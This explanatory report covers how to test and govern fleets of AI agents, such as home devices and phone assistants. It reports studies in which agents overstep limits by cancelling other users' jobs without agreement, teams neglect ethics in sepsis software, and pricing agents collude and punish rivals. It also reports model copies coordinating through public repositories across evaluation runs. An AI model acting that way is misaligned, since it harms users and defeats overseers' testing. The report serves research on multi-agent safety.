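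Long tasks widen the gap between small and large models. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026), teams explore, build and fight in a simulated world where some jobs need several agents at once. On the easiest setting, Llama 3.1 8B earned 0.8 per cent of the available reward and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18.1 per cent. Even strong models didn't always work well together. GPT-5.4 earned 14.1 per cent of the reward for ordinary jobs but only 7.0 per cent for joint ones. Tessera and colleagues found that exchanging messages helped coordination more than memory or extra reasoning did, but devices connected only by a power cable can't do this.

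### The sceptical case, and how well the replies hold up

A sceptic could object that these experiments give small models things they would lack on a phone. A program introduces the agents to one another, shows them the relevant choices and usually tells them what earns points. A phone model can take in only limited text at once, because longer text uses more of the phone's working memory. It may also have no record of past encounters and no permission to read what other agents have left behind. Its training doesn't reward it for matching another device's choices.

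Small models can also be poor at the reasoning that strategic coordination needs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B played a signalling game differently when researchers changed the labels but not the payoffs, for example by translating the labels into German. Both models are several times the size of most phone models. Models whose strategy can change with the wording are unlikely to sustain a delicate arrangement with a stranger's device.

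Experiments answer the objection about memory better than they answer the others. Agents needed a record of only five past encounters to form a convention, and that would fit in a short prompt. De Nobili and colleagues' agents relied on a list that a program kept for them, and the agents in the majority experiment had no memory at all. Agents can also use their environment as memory, as OpenAI's agents did with the wiki, since they started each run with nothing. But this evidence is much stronger for copying and simple conventions than for collusion, because Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents worked from a far longer record.

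Models that run on devices are also improving, although the evidence on coordination is uneven. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, Qwen1.5-7B never formed a convention, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size, always formed one with the standard list. In Sinishaw and colleagues' team games with two actions, Gemma 4 E4B did better than the older Gemma 3 4B. Much of the most discouraging evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. Results published for it in 2025 may understate what the models now on phones can do, even though many of those are smaller. Repeating Riedl's guessing task with a current 4-billion-parameter model would be an easy way to test this.

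Many devices can avoid the limits of a small model by calling a larger one in the cloud, but none of the experiments here tested whether devices that do so coordinate better. If the cloud model does the planning, results for large models are the relevant ones, and the size of the model on the phone is a poor guide to what the device can do.

Missing permissions and the lack of training to coordinate are harder to dismiss. The small models in the naming game had no special training for it, but their instructions gave them a reason to match each other's choices. Even Johnson's agents, whose models had at most 410 million parameters, interfered with one another only because hand-written code connected their predictions to a shared resource. A manufacturer could give small models a reason to coordinate without meaning to, by prompting every appliance to "stay consistent with other devices in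 the home". With access to the hub's list of schedules as well, the models would have most of what they had in the naming game.

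## Why can testing each model separately miss what a group does?

An instruction to "stay consistent with other devices in the home" has no effect when an appliance is tested alone, so a tester could run the appliance through all its ordinary tasks without seeing what the instruction does. Even devices that ignore one another can look normal in separate tests and still cause trouble in large numbers.

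Two hypothetical fleets have 1,000 devices each. Every minute, a device draws either one unit of power or none. In the first fleet, each device tosses its own fair coin to decide. In the second, every device reads the same clock and draws power only in even-numbered minutes. A tester who checks one device from either fleet at many random times will find it drawing power about half the time, with no pattern in the results.

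Both fleets draw 500 units on average, but the second fleet's total varies much more. In the first, the independent choices mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. In the second, the total is always either 0 or 1,000, so the standard deviation is 500. The correlation *r* in the variance formula used earlier for car chargers is 0 for the first fleet and 1 for the second.

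Testing a single device gives an estimate of how likely it is to draw power. The load on the grid depends on how often the devices draw power together, which their individual probabilities don't determine. Testing all 1,000 devices doesn't help if the tester checks each at its own random times, because the results would show only that each device runs half the time, not whether they run at the same time.

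But a tester who controls the clock can find the problem with one device. A device from the second fleet always draws power at 12:00 and never at 12:01, while a device from the first fleet draws power half the time at either minute. The tester has to think of varying the clock, though, and a real device has many inputs. A device might add the minute to the outdoor temperature in whole degrees and draw power when the sum is even. If the temperature varies randomly during the test, changing the clock will seem to have no effect. The tester must also know which inputs the whole fleet shares and consider what 1,000 devices would do, because a single device drawing power in even minutes is harmless.

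### When copies of a model work as a team

A test of one agent leaves out how agents working together respond to one another's messages, files and mistakes. Several studies in 2026, whose agents ran in data centres, compared a language model working alone with copies of it working together. Three came from researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme and relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models.

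In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents with different roles 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted to some degree with an ethical one. In ten, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers modelled these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies, including a lender that had grown through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

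Another language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, while teams did better on the business goals. Some of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that did what the client asked. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing who had written them also scored single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic grader gave 0.85 and 0.42, so its scores may overstate the gap somewhat.

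The teams neglected ethics partly because they divided up the work. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore any concern that their instructions didn't mention. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The gap doesn't appear with every model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because the new model behaved better both alone and in a team. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even alone.

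Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, looked for the causes in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They reused the sepsis and news tasks with five Claude models. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. With 28 cases among the 100 test patients, even perfect software would have to treat 27 people, which brings the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

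In one version, a single agent wrote all the software, and in the other, a project manager divided the job among eight coders. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
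| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Comparing a single agent with a team on the news task alone would have given no warning of what happened with sepsis. How the team is organised may matter too. Opus 4.1's sepsis gap was about 15 points in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where coders had to approve one another's work, and 5 points here, though other details also differed.

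Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help because others could. They had a language model read the records and note whether any agent had run the finished software on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Statistically adjusting for those three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16 per cent on the news task. The researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them at random, so even the higher figure isn't proof that the behaviours caused the gap.

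In their most reliable remedy, the manager first wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system, then made one coder the safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code. The next table gives the gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
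| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination more than closed the sepsis gap and closed about two-thirds of the news gap. A safety lead alone barely helped on the news task. Having coders review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system didn't reliably help either.

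These scores use the single agent's choice as the standard. A team that caught fewer sepsis cases also spent less money, and the task was both to catch cases and to limit spending. Still, the results show that the same model can resolve a conflict between goals very differently when the work is divided, which a test of one agent would not reveal.

### When each agent serves someone else

Devices on a street usually have different owners and no common task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a closer equivalent, using 77 scenarios in which a resource was too scarce to satisfy everyone. The scenarios involved researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to get changes into a software release, patients booking urgent appointments, and friends arranging a meal or trip. The study compared one agent serving all the users, called a coordinator, with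 a group of agents that each served one user and could exchange messages. It used two Claude models, two GPT models and one Qwen model, though not every model took part in every setting.

In the computing scenarios, groups of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. The gap was smaller for the software release, where the groups achieved 81 per cent and the coordinator 92 per cent. At the clinic, success meant booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking whoever lost their slot. Opus 5 groups did this for 70.5 per cent of patients and the coordinator for 84.3 per cent. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the groups did.

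A coordinator sees everyone's requests, so this comparison mainly measures how much worse the results get when the work is divided between owners. The computing scenarios also included a test closer to per-model evaluation, in which one agent served one user and nobody competed for the budget. Groups of eight and 16 did worse than both this solo agent and the coordinator.

Some failures depended on the number of agents. As the computing groups grew from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without agreement an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a tester who looked only at the group's score might have approved of it. A Claude model judged whether the other agents had agreed, and the researchers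 didn't check its judgments against people's.

Several failures had fairly simple remedies. In the meal and trip scenarios, an agent often placed the order before reading a message about someone's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of the reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the rule. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent bookings and about using information from relatives raised the groups' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, which was higher than the coordinator's rate without those instructions.

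Without the message channel, agents at the clinic could still read shared patient notes. On the runs that allowed a comparison, Opus 5 groups there did better without messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent). In the computing scenarios, which had no such notes, groups without messages achieved only 7 per cent of the best result.

A team lead improved the computing results too, but appointing one requires authority over every agent. Nobody has that authority if a street's batteries come from three manufacturers. All these agents also ran on large models, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence of how models on phones would behave.

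### Apps that were harmless one at a time

Phone security has faced a similar problem for years. Android limits what each app can do through permissions, and security companies mostly check apps one by one. An app that can read a phone's contacts but can't use the internet looks fairly safe, and so does one that can use the internet but can't read the contacts. But if the first app passes the contacts to the second, the second can send them to a stranger. Researchers demonstrated such an attack in 2011, using one app that picked up banking details during phone calls and another that sent them out.

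*Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of two or more apps as having collusion potential if the apps together can carry out a known kind of attack, each app performs at least one step, and the apps can pass information to one another. A collection of 50,000 apps contains about 1.25 billion pairs and 21 trillion groups of three, far too many to test. The researchers instead summarised what each app could access, send and receive, then used a program to search the summaries for dangerous combinations.

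*Wild Android collusions* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes what the team believed was the first case of app collusion found outside a laboratory. In a collection of more than 50,000 apps, the team found 5,056 app packages, all versions of 20 apps, that contained the same harmful library. When several of these apps were on one phone, they identified which had the most access, and that one did the harmful work. Security researchers already knew that the library was dangerous, but they had missed the cooperation. Benton Institute's *When Apps Secretly Team Up to Steal Your Data* (2017) describes another study that found more than 20,000 pairs of apps that leak data.

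Finding a dangerous combination doesn't prove bad intent. Apps may exchange data for a legitimate reason, or a careless developer may have left data open to other apps, and either can leave the same traces on the phone as deliberate collusion. Intent is an even less useful guide with AI agents. The library's programmers wrote the cooperation into its code, but a language model with access to private records might pass something on just because another agent requests it in a note.

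### Can tests of one agent predict the group?

Blasco and colleagues were able to find suspicious combinations of apps from separate summaries of each app because the summaries covered what each app could exchange with others. This suggests that individual tests of models might be enough, without group tests, if they measured how a model responds to other agents as well as how it behaves alone.

The best evidence for this view comes from a study whose main message is a warning about groups. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control and gun rights to cats and dogs. As in the majority-following experiment described earlier, agents picked a side after seeing everyone else's choices, usually in groups of 50. Because the models often favoured one side,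 the earlier formula needs an extra term for bias, *h*:

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

As before, *m* is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group, and β is the majority force. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If everyone else supports the second, it picks the first only 3 per cent of the time. The group settles where its members' choices reproduce the division they see:

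*m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*))

With these numbers there are two stable solutions. In one, about 99 per cent of the group supports the first opinion. In the other, about 96 per cent supports the second, even though every agent leans the other way. A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough:

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For a β of 2, the limit is about 0.27. The researchers estimated β and *h* by measuring how agents responded to different majorities. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent did for GPT-5 mini. They then tested 20 opinion pairs for each model, starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model disfavoured. For most pairs, the formula correctly predicted whether the group would stay on that side or return to the favoured one.

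The theory also predicted roughly how many outsiders it would take to change a group's opinion. In one experiment, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed sides to a group of 50. The group moved to the other side and stayed there after the added agents were removed. In the worked example, the theory gives a threshold of 15 outsiders for a group of 50.

De Marzo and colleagues call such outcomes misaligned, by which they mean only that the group supports the side it would not have reached from an even split. It is harmless for a group of agents to settle on dogs instead of cats, but conformity can matter in more serious cases. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent in the Hugging Face attack that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue, which it could not have done in a test without peers.

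Prediction from individual habits has also had some success outside the laboratory. De Marzo and colleagues used a simulation with simple copying rules to reproduce how agents spread across the pages of the OpenAI agents' wiki. In the simulation, 8.4 per cent of pages attracted at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7 per cent on the real wiki. But the researchers took the page-creation rate from the same records they were trying to reproduce, so the result shows that copying can explain what happened but doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it.

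The opinion experiments made prediction unusually easy. Each agent saw a list of 49 others, each holding one of two opinions, so about 560 trillion lists were possible. But the researchers shuffled the lists and gave the agents random names, so only the number of agents holding each opinion should matter, which leaves just 50 possibilities. A coder in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, by contrast, had to respond to instructions, unfinished code and other agents' mistakes, which nobody can reduce to a single number.

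Small errors in measuring single agents can also lead to wrong predictions about the group. With a β of 2, in an evenly divided group, an agent picks its favoured side 73 per cent of the time if its *h* is 0.25 and 75 per cent of the time if its *h* is 0.28. Yet a group of the first kind of agent can get stuck on the side its members don't favour, while a group of the second kind can't. Rewording the prompt changed β and *h* enough to move some opinion pairs across the threshold between these two outcomes. Group size also matters. In these experiments the majority force stayed about the same or grew in larger groups, whereas most models in the earlier majority-following experiment conformed less as the list got longer.

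The smaller models in the study generally conformed less, so phone models might be less likely to get stuck. But even the smallest had 8 billion parameters, more than most phone models use for a request, and the agents were choosing opinions rather than deciding when to draw power.

The team experiments don't settle the argument either. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that single-agent tests can't predict how a team will behave, but their single agents had no teammates to respond to. A fairer test of the objection would put one agent in a coder's role, supply its teammates' work from a script and record whether the agent checks the finished software. Researchers could then use the result to predict how real teams would behave, but none of these studies tried this. The method might work for one task and fail for another, since the mechanism that explained most of the sepsis gap explained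 little of the news gap.

Even isolating an agent during a test can be difficult. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across separate evaluation runs.

Individual tests are most likely to predict what a group does when the devices are simple. If a charger responds only to the time, the tariff and the voltage, an engineer could measure its response to each combination and calculate what a street of chargers would do, given how the wiring links their voltages. An assistant that reads calendar entries written by other assistants could receive almost any text, so no tester could try every input.

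## How could a whole fleet be tested, and does anyone have to do it?

A manufacturer can test for group effects in stages, starting where mistakes do the least harm, though it can't try every note that one assistant might leave for another. It can first put one copy of the model among simulated neighbours, then run larger and larger simulated groups that compete for something scarce. Next, it can release the model to a randomly chosen set of real homes and withhold it from the others, then monitor fleet-wide totals once everyone has it. The most useful test at every stage before full release is an influence test, in which the tester changes one agent's action at random and measures what the others do.

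### Changing one agent and measuring the others

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether battery B on the street copies battery A. Power is cheap on half of all nights. In records for 200 nights, B charged at midnight on 63 of the 100 nights when A did, but on only 32 of the 100 nights when A stayed idle, so B seems to follow A.

The engineer then takes control of A for another 200 nights and tosses a coin each evening to decide whether it charges.

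| | B charges when A charges | B charges when A is idle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 63% | 32% | +31 points |
| A coin decides for A | 35% | 60% | −25 points |

B is less likely to charge when A is charging. On cheap nights, B charges 95 per cent of the time if A is idle and 70 per cent if A is charging. On expensive nights, it charges 25 per cent of the time if A is idle and never if A is charging. The records hid this because, without the coin, A charged on 90 per cent of cheap nights and 10 per cent of expensive ones. When A was charging, power was usually cheap, so B was likely to charge too. The coin removes that link because it does not depend on the tariff. With 100 nights in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so an effect of 25 points is clear. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take more than 700 nights in each group, so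 the engineer should test many streets at once to detect small effects.

In this case the engineer could also have found the answer in the records, by comparing cheap nights only with other cheap nights. That works if the records include every common cause. Devices in a fleet may share weights, a recent update, the weather and a televised football match, and some of these will be missing from the records. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers generally can't separate influence from similarity by observing a social network, unless they make strong assumptions. Economists call a related difficulty the reflection problem. If students' study habits depend on both their classmates' habits and their classmates' backgrounds, the two effects can be impossible to tell apart (*Networks*, 2016).

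*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) describes twelve agents trained separately, with no messages, shared weights or joint rewards. Agents in the same group still gave identical outputs 98.4 per cent of the time, because each had learned to imitate the same model answers. Software that checked for matching behaviour would flag all twelve. Riedl's synergy measure is meant to detect something subtler than matching, but it also relies on observed behaviour. It is therefore better for choosing which groups to test than for replacing the test.

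The engineer must also compare nights by the result of the coin toss, even when the battery did something else. Suppose owners override the test so often that the coin changes A's behaviour on only 80 per cent of nights. Leaving out the other nights could bring the bias back, because owners may override the test mainly when power is cheap. Comparing all the nights by coin toss gives a difference of −20 points, and dividing by 0.8 recovers the effect of −25 points. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses the same correction to measure how much one language-model agent can influence another, after randomly choosing which agents are told to try.

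A tester can run the same simulated evening twice. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one round. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any later difference came almost entirely from the cut. If the rival charges 1.81 in the original market but 1.63 in the copy, it has matched the cut in full.

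Tran and Yu's results show why a tester needs to do this even when prices already look suspicious. They trained pricing agents from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which is smaller than most language models on phones. Some agents were trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds could earn about 96 per cent of the extra profit available to a cartel. But the first kind did not respond to a price cut, so a seller that cheated would have gained. The second kind matched the cut in the run that Tran and Yu report in most detail, and the punishment was strong enough to count as enforcement in four of nine runs.

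To show that a seller is punishing a rival's price cut, a tester has to subtract the response expected from a seller interested only in its current profit. In this market, such a seller would still follow 29 to 44 per cent of the cut. Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices without any training, and only one clearly punished price cuts. Some of the high prices in earlier experiments may therefore have come from models misjudging the market.

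### From one model to a simulated street

The cheapest test puts one model among scripted devices. For the heat pump, a tester could write a home hub's list of schedules, run the model many times, then change a single entry and run it again. The scripted devices should include some that take more than their share, some that leave false notes and some that do nothing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, recommends testing against a range of simulated agents when the real ones are unknown. It warns that the result depends heavily on the tester's guesses about how other companies build their agents.

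Next, the tester replaces the scripts with real copies of the model and increases their number, because passing the test at one size doesn't show that a larger group is safe. On the street with room for 60 batteries, groups of 10, 30 and 60 can all start at midnight without trouble, but a sixty-first battery causes an overload. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a mathematical model of agents that are far more capable than a thermostat and can copy themselves. A small population of these agents dies out, but a larger population of the same agents grows.

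A tester should try several levels of scarcity at each group size, because Johnson's small models did well or badly depending on how much of the resource there was per agent. The groups should also include old and new versions of the model and other makers' devices, as they would be mixed on a real street.

Finding rare failures takes many simulated runs. If a simulated street gets through 300 nights without an overload, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent a night, because a street with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of 300 good nights in a row. Across 10,000 real streets, that rate would mean 100 overloads a night. Reid and colleagues say that the number of possible situations grows combinatorially with the number of agents, so researchers simplify their simulations, which makes them very different from real use.

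Commercial sensitivities can also make it hard to coordinate tests of rival companies' agents, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. Reid and colleagues propose a shared test environment that every participating company must use. Three battery makers could do this without revealing their models' weights by sending finished devices to an independent laboratory, which would wire them to one transformer.

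### Releasing an update in stages

Software companies already release new features to a few users before everyone else. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes such gradual releases as a standard part of large experimentation systems, and *Safe Velocity* (2019), a Microsoft guide, recommends combining them with controlled experiments. But an ordinary 1 per cent release would update only about one battery in a street of 100, and one battery couldn't cause crowding. A manufacturer looking for group effects should instead pick whole streets at random and update most of the devices on them, leaving a random few without the update.

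Suppose an update makes car chargers claim spare capacity faster. The manufacturer installs it on 80 per cent of the chargers on the chosen streets and counts how many cars are fully charged by 7 a.m.

| Chargers | Cars full by 7 a.m. |
|---|---|
| On streets without the update | 95% |
| Updated, on chosen streets | 93% |
| Held back, on chosen streets | 85% |

On the chosen streets as a whole, 91.4 per cent of cars are full, 3.6 points fewer than elsewhere. Even the updated chargers do slightly worse than chargers on untouched streets. They do 8 points better than their neighbours only because they take capacity from them, so a comparison within the chosen streets makes the update look like an improvement.

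*Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) explains the statistics of this design using a trial of mailings about school attendance. In homes with several eligible students, the researchers chose one at random as the subject of the mailings. Counting the effect on the other students in the home reduced the estimated cost of an extra day at school from about $5 to about $3. Spillovers can therefore be helpful, and leaving them out of a test can lead to undervaluing a product as well as overvaluing it.

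A staged rollout can also help show whether devices affect one another. If they don't, the measured benefit of an update should stay about the same as it goes from 10 to 50 per cent of devices. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) develops formal tests for this that work even if nobody knows how users affect one another. It includes a LinkedIn experiment, in a marketplace where users competed, in which the estimate changed drastically between stages. With chargers, a change could also come from colder weather, so the manufacturer should withhold the update from some streets throughout the rollout. It can't do so for long if the update also fixes a security flaw.

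### Monitoring totals without reading anyone's phone

After full release, no untouched group remains for comparison, and the manufacturer can only monitor. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends logging agents' messages, actions, and memory reads and writes by default. Reid and colleagues suggest also reviewing agents' written reasoning. In a company's data centre, the main obstacle is cost. On a phone, the same logs would contain the owner's diary and family messages, which on-device processing is supposed to keep private.

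Some monitoring avoids the conflict. A meter on the street's transformer measures total load without any data from the batteries' models. Phones can report through secure aggregation, which gives the vendor a sum and hides each contribution. These totals can reveal correlation, because the variance formula for car chargers also works in reverse:

*r* = [Var(*A*)/(*Np*(1 − *p*)) − 1]/(*N* − 1)

In the earlier example of 1,000 chargers, a measured standard deviation of 146 would mean that *r* is about 0.1. The monitor should compare the same hour on different nights, since demand also varies with the time of day.

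The formula can't show whether the chargers responded to one another or to the tariff, but a randomised experiment could. If each phone records whether the experiment has changed its neighbour's behaviour, the vendor needs only one total for each group. The experiment would therefore protect privacy better than a search through everyone's logs.

Differential privacy makes frequent reporting harder. For a single count of active homes, a common method adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The simplest way to keep the same protection over a whole day is to increase the noise in proportion to the number of reports. The standard deviation is then about 34 for hourly totals and 2,000 for totals every minute. Noise of 2,000 barely matters in a fleet of a million, where a correlation of 0.01 makes the total vary by about 46,000. On a street of 100 homes, even the hourly noise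 could hide an overload. More refined methods add less noise, but the problem is always harder for small groups, and many of the effects that matter are local.

Aggregate statistics also tell a vendor only about the things it chose to measure. A vendor could count how many hubs contain a schedule name longer than 50 characters, but the count wouldn't show that two assistants had begun using those names to pass on a trick. Someone would have to read the names to discover that. Vendors could ask volunteers for permission, and they should recruit whole households, because if 1 per cent of phones joined at random, there would be only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both phones in a given pair were in the study.

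### Design changes that make trouble less likely

Random delays have the clearest legal backing of any remedy, although *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* let owners of British car chargers cancel them. Draft rules in the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) would, from 31 December 2027, extend delays of up to ten minutes to electric heating and home batteries where there is a risk of "herding". BEAMA, a trade association for electrical manufacturers, opposes delays for home heating and wants car chargers to use them only where herding is a real danger to the local network.

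Delays would have to be much longer than ten minutes to lower the peak. If each car charges for three hours and starts at a random time within a window of *W* hours, the average share charging at the busiest time is 3/*W*. With a six-hour window, an average of 50 cars on a street of 100 would be charging at that time. The number would still exceed 60 about 2 per cent of the time during the busiest period, and the last cars to start would finish at 9 a.m., after many owners had left for work.

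A coordinator can use the capacity more efficiently. For example, a controller at the transformer could hand out 60 charging slots and give the earliest ones to people who leave early. Reid and colleagues recommend quotas, prices or rationing, along with automatic circuit breakers that slow or pause activity when total use passes a limit. They also suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, to dampen feedback. All of these require authority over every device. A coordinator is also a single point of failure, so devices need a safe rule for when it goes offline, such as waiting a random time instead of all starting at once. Whoever runs the coordinator could also favour some customers or hold back supply.

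Limiting what devices can write for one another reduces the information they can exchange. A hub schedule entry that stores only the hour of the day can carry about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24), while a 50-character name made of letters and spaces could carry nearly 240. Replacing free text with fixed fields would remove most of this capacity and leave the schedule usable. Where free text is necessary, labeling each entry with the agent that wrote it would help investigators trace a false instruction to its source. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents may still signal through the timing or order of their actions, and that restricting communication can also prevent useful cooperation.

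Updates need their own checks because one download can change how every device responds. A vendor could repeat the influence tests before each release, including with the adapters and instructions that apps use. It could also stagger installation over several weeks and keep the old version ready to restore. The vendor can take these precautions without knowing which trait an update might spread. However, they delay improvements and leave different versions running side by side, which could itself cause miscoordination.

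### Are written rules enough?

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods used against human cartels into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. They propose an AI version of each. For example, a platform could restrict an agent's tools after a violation, reward the first agent that reports a cartel, or show sellers their rivals' prices only as delayed averages.

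Several of these would be hard to apply to a fleet. A company could evade a ban on one model by changing its weights slightly and releasing it under a new name. Leniency would have little effect on an agent that has learned to keep prices high without representing this as collusion. Market design looks more practical because it doesn't require identifying the agent at fault. The window cleaners' phone assistants check one another's prices every morning. Hiding those prices would make undercutting harder to punish, but it would also make it harder for customers to compare prices.

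*Institutional AI* compared a written ban on collusion with enforced rules. Two simulated companies, each run by a language model in a data centre, repeatedly decided how much to make of each of two products. They could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. In one version, the prompt prohibited this. In another, a simple program checked the public market data and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The researchers ran each version 90 times and rated how far the companies had divided the market, from 0 to 4.

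| Rules | Average rating | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The study concludes that "declarative prohibitions do not reliably bind under optimisation pressure". The average rating fell under enforcement for all six combinations of models, which is strong evidence for enforcement within this market. The evidence against written rules is more mixed. The prohibition lowered the rating for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60, though GPT-5 mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment. A vendor therefore can't assume such an instruction will work, and should test it in the market where the agent will operate.

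The enforcement program also used some of the same measures as the final rating, so the companies may have learned to avoid the patterns that led to fines without competing much harder. Their total profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines accounted for some of that drop. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the companies often started to divide the market and then stopped.

Enforcement works if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If *p* is the chance of detection, *S* the penalty and Δπ the extra profit,

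*pS* ≥ Δπ

If a battery earns an extra 4 pence an evening by holding back power and the market operator catches it one time in ten, the penalty must be at least 40 pence to cancel the gain. Privacy rules that make detection less likely would require larger penalties, which do more harm when the operator punishes the wrong battery. Experts also disagree about how many of the rules to make public. *Institutional AI* published all its rules so that companies could see how to comply, but Reid and colleagues would keep the trigger for a circuit breaker secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below it.

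### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, that gives

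6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³

This is less than a fiftieth of the threshold. The developer would need to train the model on about 560 trillion tokens to reach it. The Act also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, which can matter for small models trained on the output of large ones. Using a model with 200 billion active parameters to generate a trillion tokens for the small one would add about 4 × 10²³ operations, more than twice the original figure. The total would still be about 6 per cent of the threshold.

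The threshold is based on how much computing went into training, regardless of how many phones run the model. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, using criteria that include its number of users and its reach in the European market. The Commission could therefore cover a widely used phone model, but the developer has no duty to run fleet tests unless the Commission acts.

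The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI follows the same division. Its safety chapter lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict between AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk, but the chapter applies only to models classed as systemic-risk. A 3-billion-parameter model would probably still count as general-purpose, since the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough minimum. Its developer would then have to supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An app developer that adds a small adapter would normally avoid these duties, because the guidelines' criterion is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

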